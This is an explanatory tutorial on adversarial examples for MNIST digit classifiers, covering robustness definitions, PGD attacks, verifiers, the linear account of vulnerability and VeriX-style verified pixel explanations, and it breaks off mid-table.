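# Why a classifier can label a perturbed digit as another digit: pixel-level explanations and robust versus non-robust inputs

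## Digit images, small changes and robust inputs

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples how to map pixels to labels. A good network reads about 99 in 100 handwritten digits correctly. The same network may change its answer when many pixels shift by small amounts in a pattern computed to cause the error, even though a person still reads the original digit. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, credit the discovery to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, whose paper *Intriguing properties of neural networks* appeared in 2013. Only some images keep their label under every such change, and identifying which pixels make the difference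 first requires exact definitions of the image, the network and the change.

### From 784 pixels to one label

The usual test bed is MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image belongs to one of ten classes, the digits 0 to 9. It is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, stored as a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The strokes are white on a black background. Some pixels are grey, but Goodfellow and colleagues call the images "essentially binary" because each pixel roughly records ink or no ink.

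A small network for this task needs two rounds of arithmetic. In the first it forms, say, 64 different weighted sums of the 784 pixel values, adds a constant to each, and replaces every negative result with zero. The replacement step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and without it the whole calculation would collapse into one large weighted sum. In the second round the network forms ten weighted sums of the 64 results. With x for the image, A₁ and A₂ for the tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ for the constants:

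h = max(0, A₁x + b₁)

z = A₂h + b₂

The numbers z₀ to z₉ are the logits, the raw scores of the ten classes, and the label is the class with the highest logit. Larger networks repeat the first round several times. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses the same definition for a digit classifier with roughly 230,000 ReLUs.

The lead of the winning class over the runner-up is the margin. If k is the predicted class,

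margin(x) = zₖ(x) − max zᵢ(x), over all classes i other than k.

Suppose a network gives an image a logit of 8.1 for "3", 6.4 for "5" and less for every other digit. It labels the image "3" with a margin of 1.7, and a perturbation must close that gap to change the label to "5". The difficulty of doing so depends on both the margin and how quickly the two logits change with the pixels.

### The budget, and what counts as robust

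"Small change" needs a measure. The common one for digits is the maximum norm, which looks only at the pixel that has changed most:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = max |x′ⱼ − xⱼ|, over all pixels j.

The perturbation budget ε is the most that any single pixel may change. With a budget of 0.1, all 784 pixels may change at once, and each may increase or decrease by up to 0.1, but changing even one pixel by 0.2 exceeds the budget. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

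The remaining definitions follow. Given an image x, a network and a budget ε:

- an adversarial example is an image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and label(x′) ≠ label(x);
- x is robust if label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε;
- x is non-robust if label(x′) ≠ label(x) for at least one such x′.

An input x with original class k is robust if the logit difference zₖ(x′) − zᵢ(x′) stays above zero for every rival class i and every permitted x′. A large difference at x itself does not guarantee this.

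These definitions compare the network's label for a perturbed image with its label for the original, as do those in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023). Much of the literature on training compares the network's label with the true digit instead, so a misread image can never count as robust. Under the definitions used here, a misread image can be robust and, oddly, the network may label an adversarial example of a misread digit correctly.

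### Searching for an adversarial example

Nobody can try every change. If each pixel had only two options, up or down by the full budget, there would already be 2⁷⁸⁴ images to test, a number with 237 digits. The usual search, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the slope of the network's loss. The loss is a single number that grows as the rivals catch up with the class k that the attacker wants to dislodge: log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − zₖ)), summed over the other classes i. The search runs like this:

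1. Add a random change within the budget to the image.
2. Compute, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has left the budget or the range from 0 to 1, then return to step 2.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this procedure standard. On MNIST, the attack took 40 steps of 0.01 and could change each pixel by at most 0.3. A simpler attack with a single large step was enough to fool an ordinary network, reducing its accuracy on test digits from 99.2% to 6.4%.

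PGD can show that an image is non-robust by finding an adversarial example, but failing to find one doesn't show that the image is robust. Mądry and colleagues tested a network that they had trained on adversarial examples. It kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one random start, and 89.3% on the same images against 100 steps from each of 20 starts. About four digits in every hundred had therefore withstood the first search only because it was too short.

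Showing that an image is robust requires a verifier, a program that analyzes the whole region at once. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives a small example of the simplest method, which passes intervals through the network instead of numbers. The example uses the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs anywhere between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU returns a value between 0 and 2, and y also lies between 0 and 2. This proves that y ≥ 0 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. If y is instead class k's score minus a rival's, a lower bound above zero proves that the rival never overtakes k in the region. On real networks, the intervals widen from layer to layer and often become too loose to prove anything, so a verifier can return three answers: robust, non-robust (with a misclassified image), or undecided.

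### One input, one network, one budget

It makes no sense to call a digit robust without saying for which network and at which budget. The same image may be robust for one network and non-robust for its neighbour, and a larger budget can only take robustness away. The drop can be steep. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) the share of MNIST images with a proof of robustness is 84% at a budget of 0.15, 66% at 0.2 and 22% at 0.25. (The weakest verifier in that comparison proved nothing at any of the three budgets, so a certified share is a lower limit that depends on the prover as well.)

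A network that is robust on every tested image is still not robust on all images. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that every classifier that gives at least two different answers has non-robust inputs, whatever the budget. If an image that the network labels "3" is blended gradually into one that it labels "7", the label must change somewhere along the way, and a blend at the point of change has differently labelled images arbitrarily close to it. The theorem rules out robustness everywhere, but it does not affect a proof about one particular image, and most such blends are smudges that no one would write. Their conclusion that certifying robustness is futile therefore goes too far, at least for digits.

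A robust label can be wrong, because robustness measures how well a label withstands small changes to the image, not whether it is correct. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), a certifier proved the label stable for 95.74% of the 10,000 MNIST test images, but stable and correct for only 95.40%. The difference is about 34 digits that the network mislabels, and no change within the budget would alter those labels.

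The word "robust" can also describe a network or a feature. A network is called robust if it labels a large share of test images correctly under every permitted change. That share is its robust accuracy, and a network with high robust accuracy still has non-robust inputs. A robust feature is a pattern in the data, such as a long vertical stroke, that still indicates the right class after small changes to the pixels. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, makes it more likely to rely on such features.

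### What "looks unchanged" means for a digit

Under a budget of 0.05, a black background pixel can rise from 0 to 0.05, which is about 13 steps on the usual scale of 255 grey levels. It is still nearly black, and the change is easy to overlook. Under a budget of 0.3, it can rise by about 77 steps, to dark grey. It cannot go below 0, so an attack that would lighten some background pixels and darken others turns an even background into a patchwork of grey and black. White strokes may fade to 0.7. At worst, the contrast between ink and background shrinks from 1 to 0.4, and anyone who compares the two images will see the change.

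Researchers can hold altered photographs to a stricter standard than altered digits. The best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues changes a network's answer about a photograph with a budget of 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. An altered digit may look dirty, but people should still read it as the same digit. Goodfellow and colleagues tested MNIST at a budget of 0.25 and report that people read such images without difficulty.

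This makes some sense, because rounding every pixel to black or white would undo any change smaller than 0.5 to a purely black-and-white digit. Mądry and colleagues point out that above 0.5, an attacker can turn the whole image a uniform grey, and no classifier could be expected to classify it correctly. Because rounding is so simple, success at 0.3 is also less impressive than it sounds. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports that the best defended network at the time did little better than rounding.

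In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether small changes to an image can change which digit people see. For each of 100 random test digits, they searched for the image of another class that came closest to it after small rotations and shifts, then used that image to guide changes to the original within the perturbation budget. They asked a panel of people to label each result and counted the attack as successful when more than 70% of the panel agreed on a digit other than the original.

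| Images shown to people | Share on which people switched to another digit |
| --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 0% |
| Budget 0.3, automated changes | 21% |
| Budget 0.3, changes made by hand | 26% |
| Budget 0.4, automated changes | 37% |
| Budget 0.4, changes made by hand | 88% |

So a budget of 0.3 is large enough to turn about a quarter of digits into different digits, if the changes are designed to alter what people see. PGD changes are designed to mislead the network instead, and mostly look like noise. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network with a proof that it labels 87% of test images correctly under any change up to 0.4. On digits they had altered within that 0.4 budget, the network agreed with people 60% of the time for automated changes and 12% for hand-made ones. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the network would keep its original label even when the change had made that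 label wrong.

The maximum norm is a convenient but rough measure of whether two images look the same. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), a behavioural study, found that neither this norm nor several more elaborate measures fit what people perceive as a small change. For digits, the problem hardly arises at 0.05 but does at 0.3, so it is worth looking at the actual images when judging a claim of robustness at that budget.

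### How robust the best networks are now

Recent results on MNIST are high and barely improving. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer convolutional network to make its robustness easier to prove, and they report the best certified figures to date for ReLU networks. The gain over earlier methods is a few hundredths of a point, and they describe performance on MNIST as already saturated. Mao and colleagues obtained slightly better results under attack from networks trained on adversarial examples alone. All figures count an image only if the network also labels it correctly.

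| Network | Budget | Correct on clean images | Correct under attack | Proven correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melis and colleagues | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| Mao and colleagues, best under attack | 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| Melis and colleagues | 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| Mao and colleagues, best under attack | 0.3 | 99.51% | 95.02% | about 0% |

The zeros mean only that the verifier ran out of time on each of the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Those networks may well be as robust as the attacks suggest, but nobody has proved it. For the network trained to make proofs easier, the attack and proof results nearly agree. At 0.3, only 0.66% of images, about 66 in 10,000, were neither successfully attacked nor proved robust.

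The difference between the clean and attack columns is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies after some small change. For Melis and colleagues' network, this share is 0.7% at a budget of 0.1 and 4.2% at 0.3. It was almost 93% for the ordinary network of 2017 after one crude step at 0.3.

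## How many small pixel changes add up to a different label

One crude step can ruin an ordinary network's accuracy because each of its scores adds up the effects of all the pixels. A change too small to matter in one pixel can have a large effect when made to several hundred, if every change pushes the score the same way. The arithmetic is simplest for a classifier without ReLUs, which computes each logit as a single weighted sum of the pixels.

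### The reach of a budget

Take the predicted digit k and one rival i, and write s for the lead of k over i, that is zₖ − zᵢ. In a linear classifier this lead is also a weighted sum, s(x) = Σ wⱼxⱼ + b, where wⱼ is pixel j's weight for k minus its weight for i. If each pixel changes by some δⱼ between −ε and ε, then

s(x + δ) = s(x) + Σ wⱼδⱼ

Σ wⱼδⱼ ≥ −ε Σ |wⱼ|, with equality when every δⱼ = −ε · sign(wⱼ).

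The most damaging change therefore darkens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. This reduces the lead by ε Σ |wⱼ|. The rival catches up if the reduction is at least as large as the lead, so the smallest budget ε that can change the label is the lead divided by Σ |wⱼ|.

Goodfellow and colleagues set out this argument in 2014. With n pixels and a mean absolute weight of m, changing each pixel by at most ε can shift the score by up to εmn. This limit can grow with the number of pixels even though ε stays the same. They tested the idea on a logistic regression model, which turns one linear score into a probability, trained to tell 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits. When they changed every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that moved the score toward the wrong digit, it misclassified 99%. An attack on such a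 model needs no search, because the signs of the weights give the best change. The same pattern of plus and minus 0.25 is used for every 3, with the signs reversed for every 7.

Finding the smallest pixel change that alters a ten-digit classifier's label requires checking all nine other digits, because each has its own weights. A digit that scores lower than the runner-up can still overtake the predicted digit first if its weights differ more from the predicted digit's weights.

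### A nine-pixel example

Suppose an image has nine pixels and there are two classes. The label changes when the score reaches zero, and the budget is 0.1. For now, pixel values may go below 0 or above 1.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute weight | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 22 |
| Largest shift of the score | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

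The reach is 2.2, which is how far the full attack lowers the score. An input with a margin of 2.5 is robust because the full attack leaves it with a score of 0.3. An input with a margin of 1.5 is non-robust because the full attack takes its score to −0.7. The weights are the same in both cases, and no single pixel can change either label. The smallest budget that would change the label is 2.5/22, or about 0.114, for the first input and 1.5/22, or about 0.068, for the second.

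The directions of the changes matter as much as their size. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, there are 512 equally likely patterns, and only 18 of them lower the score by 1.5 or more. So random noise at full strength would change the label of the non-robust input about 3.5% of the time.

### From nine pixels to 784

On a full digit the individual weights can be much smaller. If the mean absolute weight is 0.1, a round number chosen for illustration, then at a budget of 0.1 the average pixel shifts the score by just 0.01, but all 784 pixels together can shift it by 0.1 × 0.1 × 784 = 7.84. A "3" that leads "5" by 1.7, as in the earlier example, could lose its label at a budget of about 0.022, which is between five and six of the 255 grey levels.

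Random noise of this size almost never changes the label. If all the weights are equally large and the signs of the changes are random, most of the shifts cancel. The typical net shift grows with the square root of the number of pixels. That square root is 28 here, which gives a shift of 0.28. A lead of 1.7 is about six times that, so the chance that noise closes it is roughly one in a billion. A network can therefore seem very stable in tests with random noise and still fail under an attack with changes of the same size.

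The limits of the pixel range shrink the reach. A black pixel can only brighten and a white pixel can only darken, so a pixel is useless to the attacker if its damaging direction is blocked. With the limits included,

reach = Σ wⱼ · min(ε, xⱼ) over pixels with positive weight + Σ |wⱼ| · min(ε, 1 − xⱼ) over pixels with negative weight.

A purely black-and-white digit might have 150 white pixels and 634 black ones, with every weight 0.1 in size. If two thirds of the white pixels have positive weights and half of the black pixels have negative ones, then 100 white and 317 black pixels can move in a damaging direction, and the reach falls from 7.84 to 4.17. That is still more than twice the lead of 1.7. Grey pixels at the edges of strokes would add a little, because they can move both ways.

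### Why black background pixels carry weight

In that calculation, the black pixels supply 3.17 of the 4.17, about three quarters of the reach. A black pixel has value 0, so it adds nothing to the score of the unaltered image whatever its weight, but the weight determines how the score changes when the pixel brightens. The absence of ink in a particular place is also often good evidence about a digit.

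In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) compared the weights of linear classifiers that separate 3s from 7s with the average 3 minus the average 7, and found a close resemblance. The weights are large in magnitude where one digit usually has ink and the other does not. In an image of a 7, some of those pixels are black, and brightening them moves the score towards "3".

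*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) reports the same dependence in a network with hidden layers. The paper's tool computes a verified explanation, which is a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the label as long as those pixels stay fixed. For one handwritten "2", the set contained parts of the white stroke and dark pixels along the left side and in the middle. Wu and colleagues suggest that the dark pixels matter because ink on the left could make the digit a "0" and ink in the middle could make it a "3". A method that divides the image into segments and picks out the most prominent would probably have kept the stroke and discarded the background.

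### What ReLUs change

A ReLU network is not linear, but it consists of linear pieces. For a given image each hidden unit is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and returns zero. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is one weighted sum. For the two-round network described earlier, the weight of pixel j in the lead of k over i is

wⱼ = Σ (A₂[k,u] − A₂[i,u]) · A₁[u,j], summed over the hidden units u that are on.

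These weights are the gradient of the lead, meaning its slope with respect to each pixel. With these weights, the reach formula is exact if no unit switches anywhere within the budget. If a unit does switch, the weights change, and the formula's result may be too high or too low.

Suppose a hidden unit has an input of 0.3, the score includes twice its output, and the absolute weights from the pixels to the unit sum to 6. Changing each pixel by up to 0.1 can lower the unit's input by 0.6, so the gradient predicts that the score will fall by 1.2. The score actually falls by 0.6, because the unit's output reaches zero halfway through the change and stays there. The gradient can also underestimate a fall when a unit is off. Suppose such a unit has an input of −0.2 and the score includes −3 times its output. The gradient at the original image predicts no change from this unit, but an attack that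 raises its input by 0.6 switches it on and lowers the score by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

The linear regions are tiny in the four-layer MNIST network, with 98% accuracy, that Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) measured in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*. They computed the straight-line distance from each test image to the nearest point where a ReLU switches on or off, and the median was 0.0006. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 moves an image a distance of 2.8, which is more than 4,000 times as far. No two of the 10,000 test images lay in the same region.

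So the gradient at an image is only a local guide to how the classifier behaves within the perturbation budget. This is why PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step, and why many verifiers, including the one De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban use, split a hard problem into cases by whether particular ReLUs are on or off.

### How well the linear estimate works anyway

The linear estimate works surprisingly well for real networks, even though the regions are this small. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked several MNIST classifiers with the single-step fast gradient sign method. At a budget of 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of a linear ten-digit classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network to 89.4%. A maxout network's hidden units return the largest of several weighted sums, so it is also piecewise linear. The maxout network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of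 97.6%.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" plots the ten logits of a maxout network for one image of a "4" against the size of a perturbation along the attack direction. The curves are visibly made of straight segments, and the wrong labels persist over a wide range of perturbation sizes. A likely reason is that when one of the many hidden units switches to a different linear piece, the effective weights from pixels to logits usually change only a little, so the curves can stay nearly straight across many linear regions.

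Goodfellow and colleagues also compared different models' mistakes on adversarial examples built for a maxout network. When the maxout network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near stored patterns, the rate was 54.3%. This fits the idea that the maxout network had learned something close to the linear classifier, though it leaves a good share of the errors unexplained.

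Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, tested the estimate on networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They applied the same formula to the loss, which an attack raises, to a first approximation, by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Across networks trained in different ways, the average gradient size almost determined the share of images whose label an attack could change. Penalizing large gradients during training protected the networks about as well as training on adversarial examples. However, ε in that comparison was only 0.5% of the pixel range. Digit studies commonly use values 20 to 60 times larger, which leave much more room for the slopes to change as the pixels change.

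### Objections to the linear account

Tanay and Griffin first dispute the idea that having more pixels makes an image easier to attack. If an image has more pixels and the weights keep their typical size, small pixel changes can shift the score further, but the score of the unaltered image also grows, and the ratio of the shift to that score need not change. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, about 51 times as many, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers misread 2.7% of digits. Making either one misread 99% took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

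Simon-Gabriel and colleagues got a different result with deep networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. Accuracy stayed the same, but the summed gradient grew with the square root of the number of inputs, and vulnerability rose with it. The original argument implied growth in direct proportion to the number of inputs because it did not account for the size of the starting weights. Standard starting weights shrink with the square root of the number of inputs, which keeps the scores at a constant size but still lets the combined effect of small pixel changes grow.

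The two experiments are compatible. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks, the effect of image size weakened and finally vanished as they penalized vulnerability more heavily during training. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers also had a fairly strong penalty, on their weights. With many pixels, small changes can add up to a large change in the classifier's score, but training determines whether that change exceeds the margin.

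Their second objection uses a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. It separates two classes of 100 by 100 images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training, the classifier's weights on the noisy half are near zero, so an attacker must turn the right half mid-grey to reach the boundary, at which point a person would hesitate as well. This refutes the claim that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples, but not the reach formula, which correctly gives about 0.5 as the smallest budget that changes the label.

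The third objection, which succeeds, is that the linear account does not predict why some classifiers fail only under visible changes and others under invisible ones. A linear digit classifier fails only under changes that people can easily see, whereas deep networks for photographs fail under changes that look like noise and that nobody notices. To Tanay and Griffin, the changes that fool the linear classifier look like a faint difference between a 3 and a 7. Tanay and Griffin explain the contrast by proposing that a boundary can tilt, in directions along which the training images hardly vary, until it lies very close to the data. In terms of the reach, such a tilt increases the sum Σ |wⱼ| while barely affecting accuracy on ordinary images.

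Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded, more broadly, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Recent measurements suggest that "too linear" is the wrong description. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) examined the boundaries where CIFAR-10 networks change their label. These boundaries were more curved near adversarial examples than between pairs of ordinary test images, and adversarial training made them flatter while moving them further away. If linearity were the problem, we would expect robust networks to have more curved boundaries. A more likely cause is the steepness of the score relative to the margin. The measurements do support the 2014 paper's claim that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than isolated pockets, because Paiton and colleagues found the boundary close to the image throughout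 subspaces of up to 50 dimensions.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that researchers have not agreed on why trained networks are so fragile. They propose that networks pack too many features into too few units. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute the fragility to the shape of the classes. The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images of that class, so almost any image is close to some of them. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust. But dimension cannot be the whole cause, because both sides of any linear boundary have full dimension, including the one between Tanay and Griffin's black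 and white half-images.

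## Finding a set of pixels that guarantees the label

A non-robust digit can keep its label even if many of its pixels change. In the nine-pixel example with a margin of 1.5, the full attack changes the label. But if the pixels with weights 5 and 4 keep their original values, changes to the other seven can lower the score by at most 1.3, so they can't change the label. The two fixed pixels are a verified explanation of that label. In a network with ReLUs, inspecting the weights isn't enough to find such a set, because the effective weights change as units switch on and off. VeriX, a tool by Wu and colleagues, finds one by freeing the pixels one at a time and running a verifier each time.

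### Sufficiency and minimality

Take an image x, a network and a budget ε, and split the pixels into a set A and the remaining pixels B. The set A is a verified explanation of label(x) if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: label(x′) = label(x) for every image x′ that equals x on all pixels in A and differs from x by at most ε on each pixel in B.
- Minimality: for every pixel i in A, some image x′ has a different label although it equals x on all of A except i, and differs from x by at most ε at i and on each pixel in B.

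The set of all pixels is always sufficient, so minimality is needed to exclude unnecessary pixels. Minimality is defined by removing single pixels, but it also implies that no smaller set inside A is sufficient. If some smaller set inside A guaranteed the label, A minus one pixel would guarantee it too, because fixing more pixels can only shrink the region of permitted images. Huang and Marques-Silva call this property monotonicity, and the algorithm below depends on it.

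The pixels in B are irrelevant: they can all change at once, in any pattern, without changing the label. This is a much stronger claim than saying that each is harmless alone. A pixel in A may also be unable to change the label by itself. In the example, the pixel with weight 4 can shift the score by only 0.4, which is too little to close the margin of 1.5. It belongs to the explanation because freeing it along with the seven irrelevant pixels would allow a shift of 1.7, which exceeds the margin.

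As with robustness, the label in question is the network's own, so a misread "3" has a verified explanation too.

The same object has several names. Wu and colleagues call it an optimal robust explanation, while Huang and Marques-Silva call it a distance-restricted abductive explanation. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) use "minimal sufficient explanation" in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. Another common name is "minimal sufficient reason", and *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) uses "sufficient reasons" in its title.

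### Why the other pixels need a limit

The earliest explanations of this kind put no limit on how much the other pixels could change. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) traces the field to two teams that worked independently. Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche explained Bayesian network classifiers by first translating the whole classifier into a decision diagram. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), used a method that works for any model that can be written as a set of constraints. For a ReLU network, a 0-or-1 variable encodes whether each hidden unit is on or off, and the rest is linear equations and inequalities. A standard solver can then decide whether any image with certain pixels fixed would get a different label.

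Ignatiev and colleagues tried this on MNIST with very small networks. Each network had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 units and only had to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. The explanations kept 63.92% of the pixels on average, or about 501 out of 784.

The explanations were so large partly because a free pixel could take any value. A free black pixel may turn white, and with enough free pixels someone could draw a complete 3 over the original 1. The explanation has to fix enough pixels to prevent that. It therefore describes what must stay in place to keep any other digit from appearing, and doesn't show whether small changes can mislead the network. It also can't separate robust from non-robust inputs, because when every pixel may take any value, no image is robust unless the network gives every image the same label.

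Huang and Marques-Silva give a small example of the effect of limiting how much the inputs may change. Their classifier takes three numbers and returns 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃; otherwise it returns 0. It labels the input (1, 1, 1) as 1. Without a limit, all three numbers must stay fixed to guarantee that label, because a large enough change to any one of them changes it. If the changes may add up to at most 1, fixing x₁ is enough, because x₂ + x₃ can rise only from 2 to 3 and would have to exceed 4 to change the label.

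According to Wu and colleagues, Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues introduced such limits in 2021 for text classifiers, where they mostly allowed each word to be replaced only by one of a finite list of similar words. A pixel can take infinitely many values within the budget, so Wu and colleagues extended the definition to images by using a verifier, which can handle a continuous region. Huang and Marques-Silva then proved more generally that any tool that can decide whether an adversarial example exists while some inputs stay fixed can also compute these explanations, for any kind of classifier the tool can handle.

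The older definition is a special case of the newer one. With a budget of ε = 1, a pixel can take any value from black to white, so a verified explanation is an unlimited one.

### Freeing one pixel at a time

VeriX needs one pass over the image:

1. Put the pixels in some order, and start with A and B empty.
2. Take the next pixel i. Let i and all pixels in B vary by up to ε, and hold every other pixel at its original value, including those still to come.
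3. Run the verifier on this region of images.
4. If the verifier proves that the label holds throughout the region, add i to B. If it finds an image with a different label, add i to A and store that image as a counterfactual.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no pixels remain.

Finding the set of pixels for one digit takes 784 verifier runs, one per pixel. Wu and colleagues adapted the procedure from a 1991 method that takes a contradictory set of linear constraints and deletes constraints one by one until a minimal contradictory subset remains.

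Verifying an image with some pixels fixed works the same way as verifying one where every pixel can vary, because a fixed pixel is an interval of zero width. Bassan and colleagues show this on a toy network with three inputs and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), the network scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46, so it chooses class 2. Now suppose the second and third inputs stay at 1 while the first varies between 0 and 1. The first hidden unit then ranges from 3 to 5, and passing the hidden units' intervals on to the output gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. Class 2 always scores higher, so the last two inputs are sufficient to guarantee the label.

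Wu and colleagues illustrate the procedure on an input with nine features, visited in order from 1 to 9. They assume the verifier's results to show how the two sets grow.

| Feature visited | Free during the check | Does the label hold? | Explanation so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | yes | empty |
| 2 | 1, 2 | yes | empty |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | yes | empty |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no | 4 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | no | 4, 5 |
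| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | yes | 4, 5 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | yes | 4, 5 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | no | 4, 5, 8 |
| 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 | yes | 4, 5, 8 |

When the check for feature 4 fails, feature 4 stays fixed at its original value during the check for feature 5 and all later checks. The final set contains features 4, 5 and 8. While these three stay fixed, the other six can change together in any way within the budget without changing the label.

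### What the verifier must deliver

Sufficiency requires a sound verifier, one that reports a proof only if the label holds over the whole region. Before the first step no pixel is free, so the label trivially holds. VeriX then adds a pixel to B only after the verifier proves that the label holds with the whole enlarged set free. The last successful run therefore proves the label for the final set B, as sufficiency requires. Anyone can check an explanation's sufficiency with a single run of another verifier.

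An attack such as PGD cannot replace the verifier, because whenever the attack missed an adversarial example, VeriX would free a pixel that should stay fixed. The mistake would affect every later step, since some combination of changes to the pixels in the set B would already alter the label.

Minimality also requires a complete verifier, one that always reaches a decision. With such a verifier, VeriX puts pixel i into the explanation only if the verifier finds an image with a different label by changing only i and the pixels already freed. VeriX never fixes a pixel again after freeing it, so at the end the same image still shows that i cannot be freed. VeriX therefore needs to check each pixel only once.

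If the verifier is incomplete, it sometimes returns "undecided". VeriX then keeps the pixel fixed, so the guarantee still holds, but the explanation may contain pixels that could have been free. Wu and colleagues measured this effect by replacing their complete verifier with DeepPoly, which propagates bounds through the network without splitting the problem into cases. At a budget of 0.05, the average explanation of an MNIST digit grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels. For traffic signs at a budget of 0.005, it grew only from 357.0 to 385.2, because the bounds over such a small region are usually tight enough to give a definite answer.

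In practice, verifiers always run with a time limit, which makes even a complete verifier incomplete. Wu and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per check. Huang and Marques-Silva likewise treat a check that runs out of time as if it found an adversarial example. They call the result a weak explanation because it is sufficient but perhaps not minimal.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban think this hides too much, because the explanation mixes pixels that have a counterfactual with pixels on which the verifier reached no decision. They propose three groups: invariants, for which the verifier has a proof; counterfactuals, for which it has found an image with a different label; and unknowns. Unknown pixels remain free during later checks, which enlarges the region and makes it easier to find counterfactuals for the remaining pixels.

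One example is a small network that classifies medical records with nine features. The usual procedure finds a counterfactual for feature 6, runs out of time on features 7 and 9, and returns all three. The new procedure marks feature 7 as unknown and lets it vary, and the verifier then finds counterfactuals for features 6, 8 and 9. The new explanation has four features instead of three, but three of them have a counterfactual record, compared with one under the usual procedure.

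However, the larger set is not minimal in the original sense, because the usual procedure had already proved that feature 8 may vary as long as 6, 7 and 9 stay fixed. The evidence against letting feature 8 vary depends on also letting the undecided feature 7 change. A complete verifier would leave no unknowns, and the two definitions would coincide.

### The same image, 44 explanations

The procedure doesn't specify the order of the pixels, which affects the result. The nine-pixel image with a margin of 1.5 and a budget of 0.1 shows how much the order matters. For this image, the verifier only needs to add up the weights of the free pixels and multiply the sum by 0.1 to get their reach. A set of free pixels is safe if its reach is below 1.5.

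| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small weights first: weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Reach if this pixel is free too | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Outcome | free | free | free | free | free | free | free | fixed | fixed |
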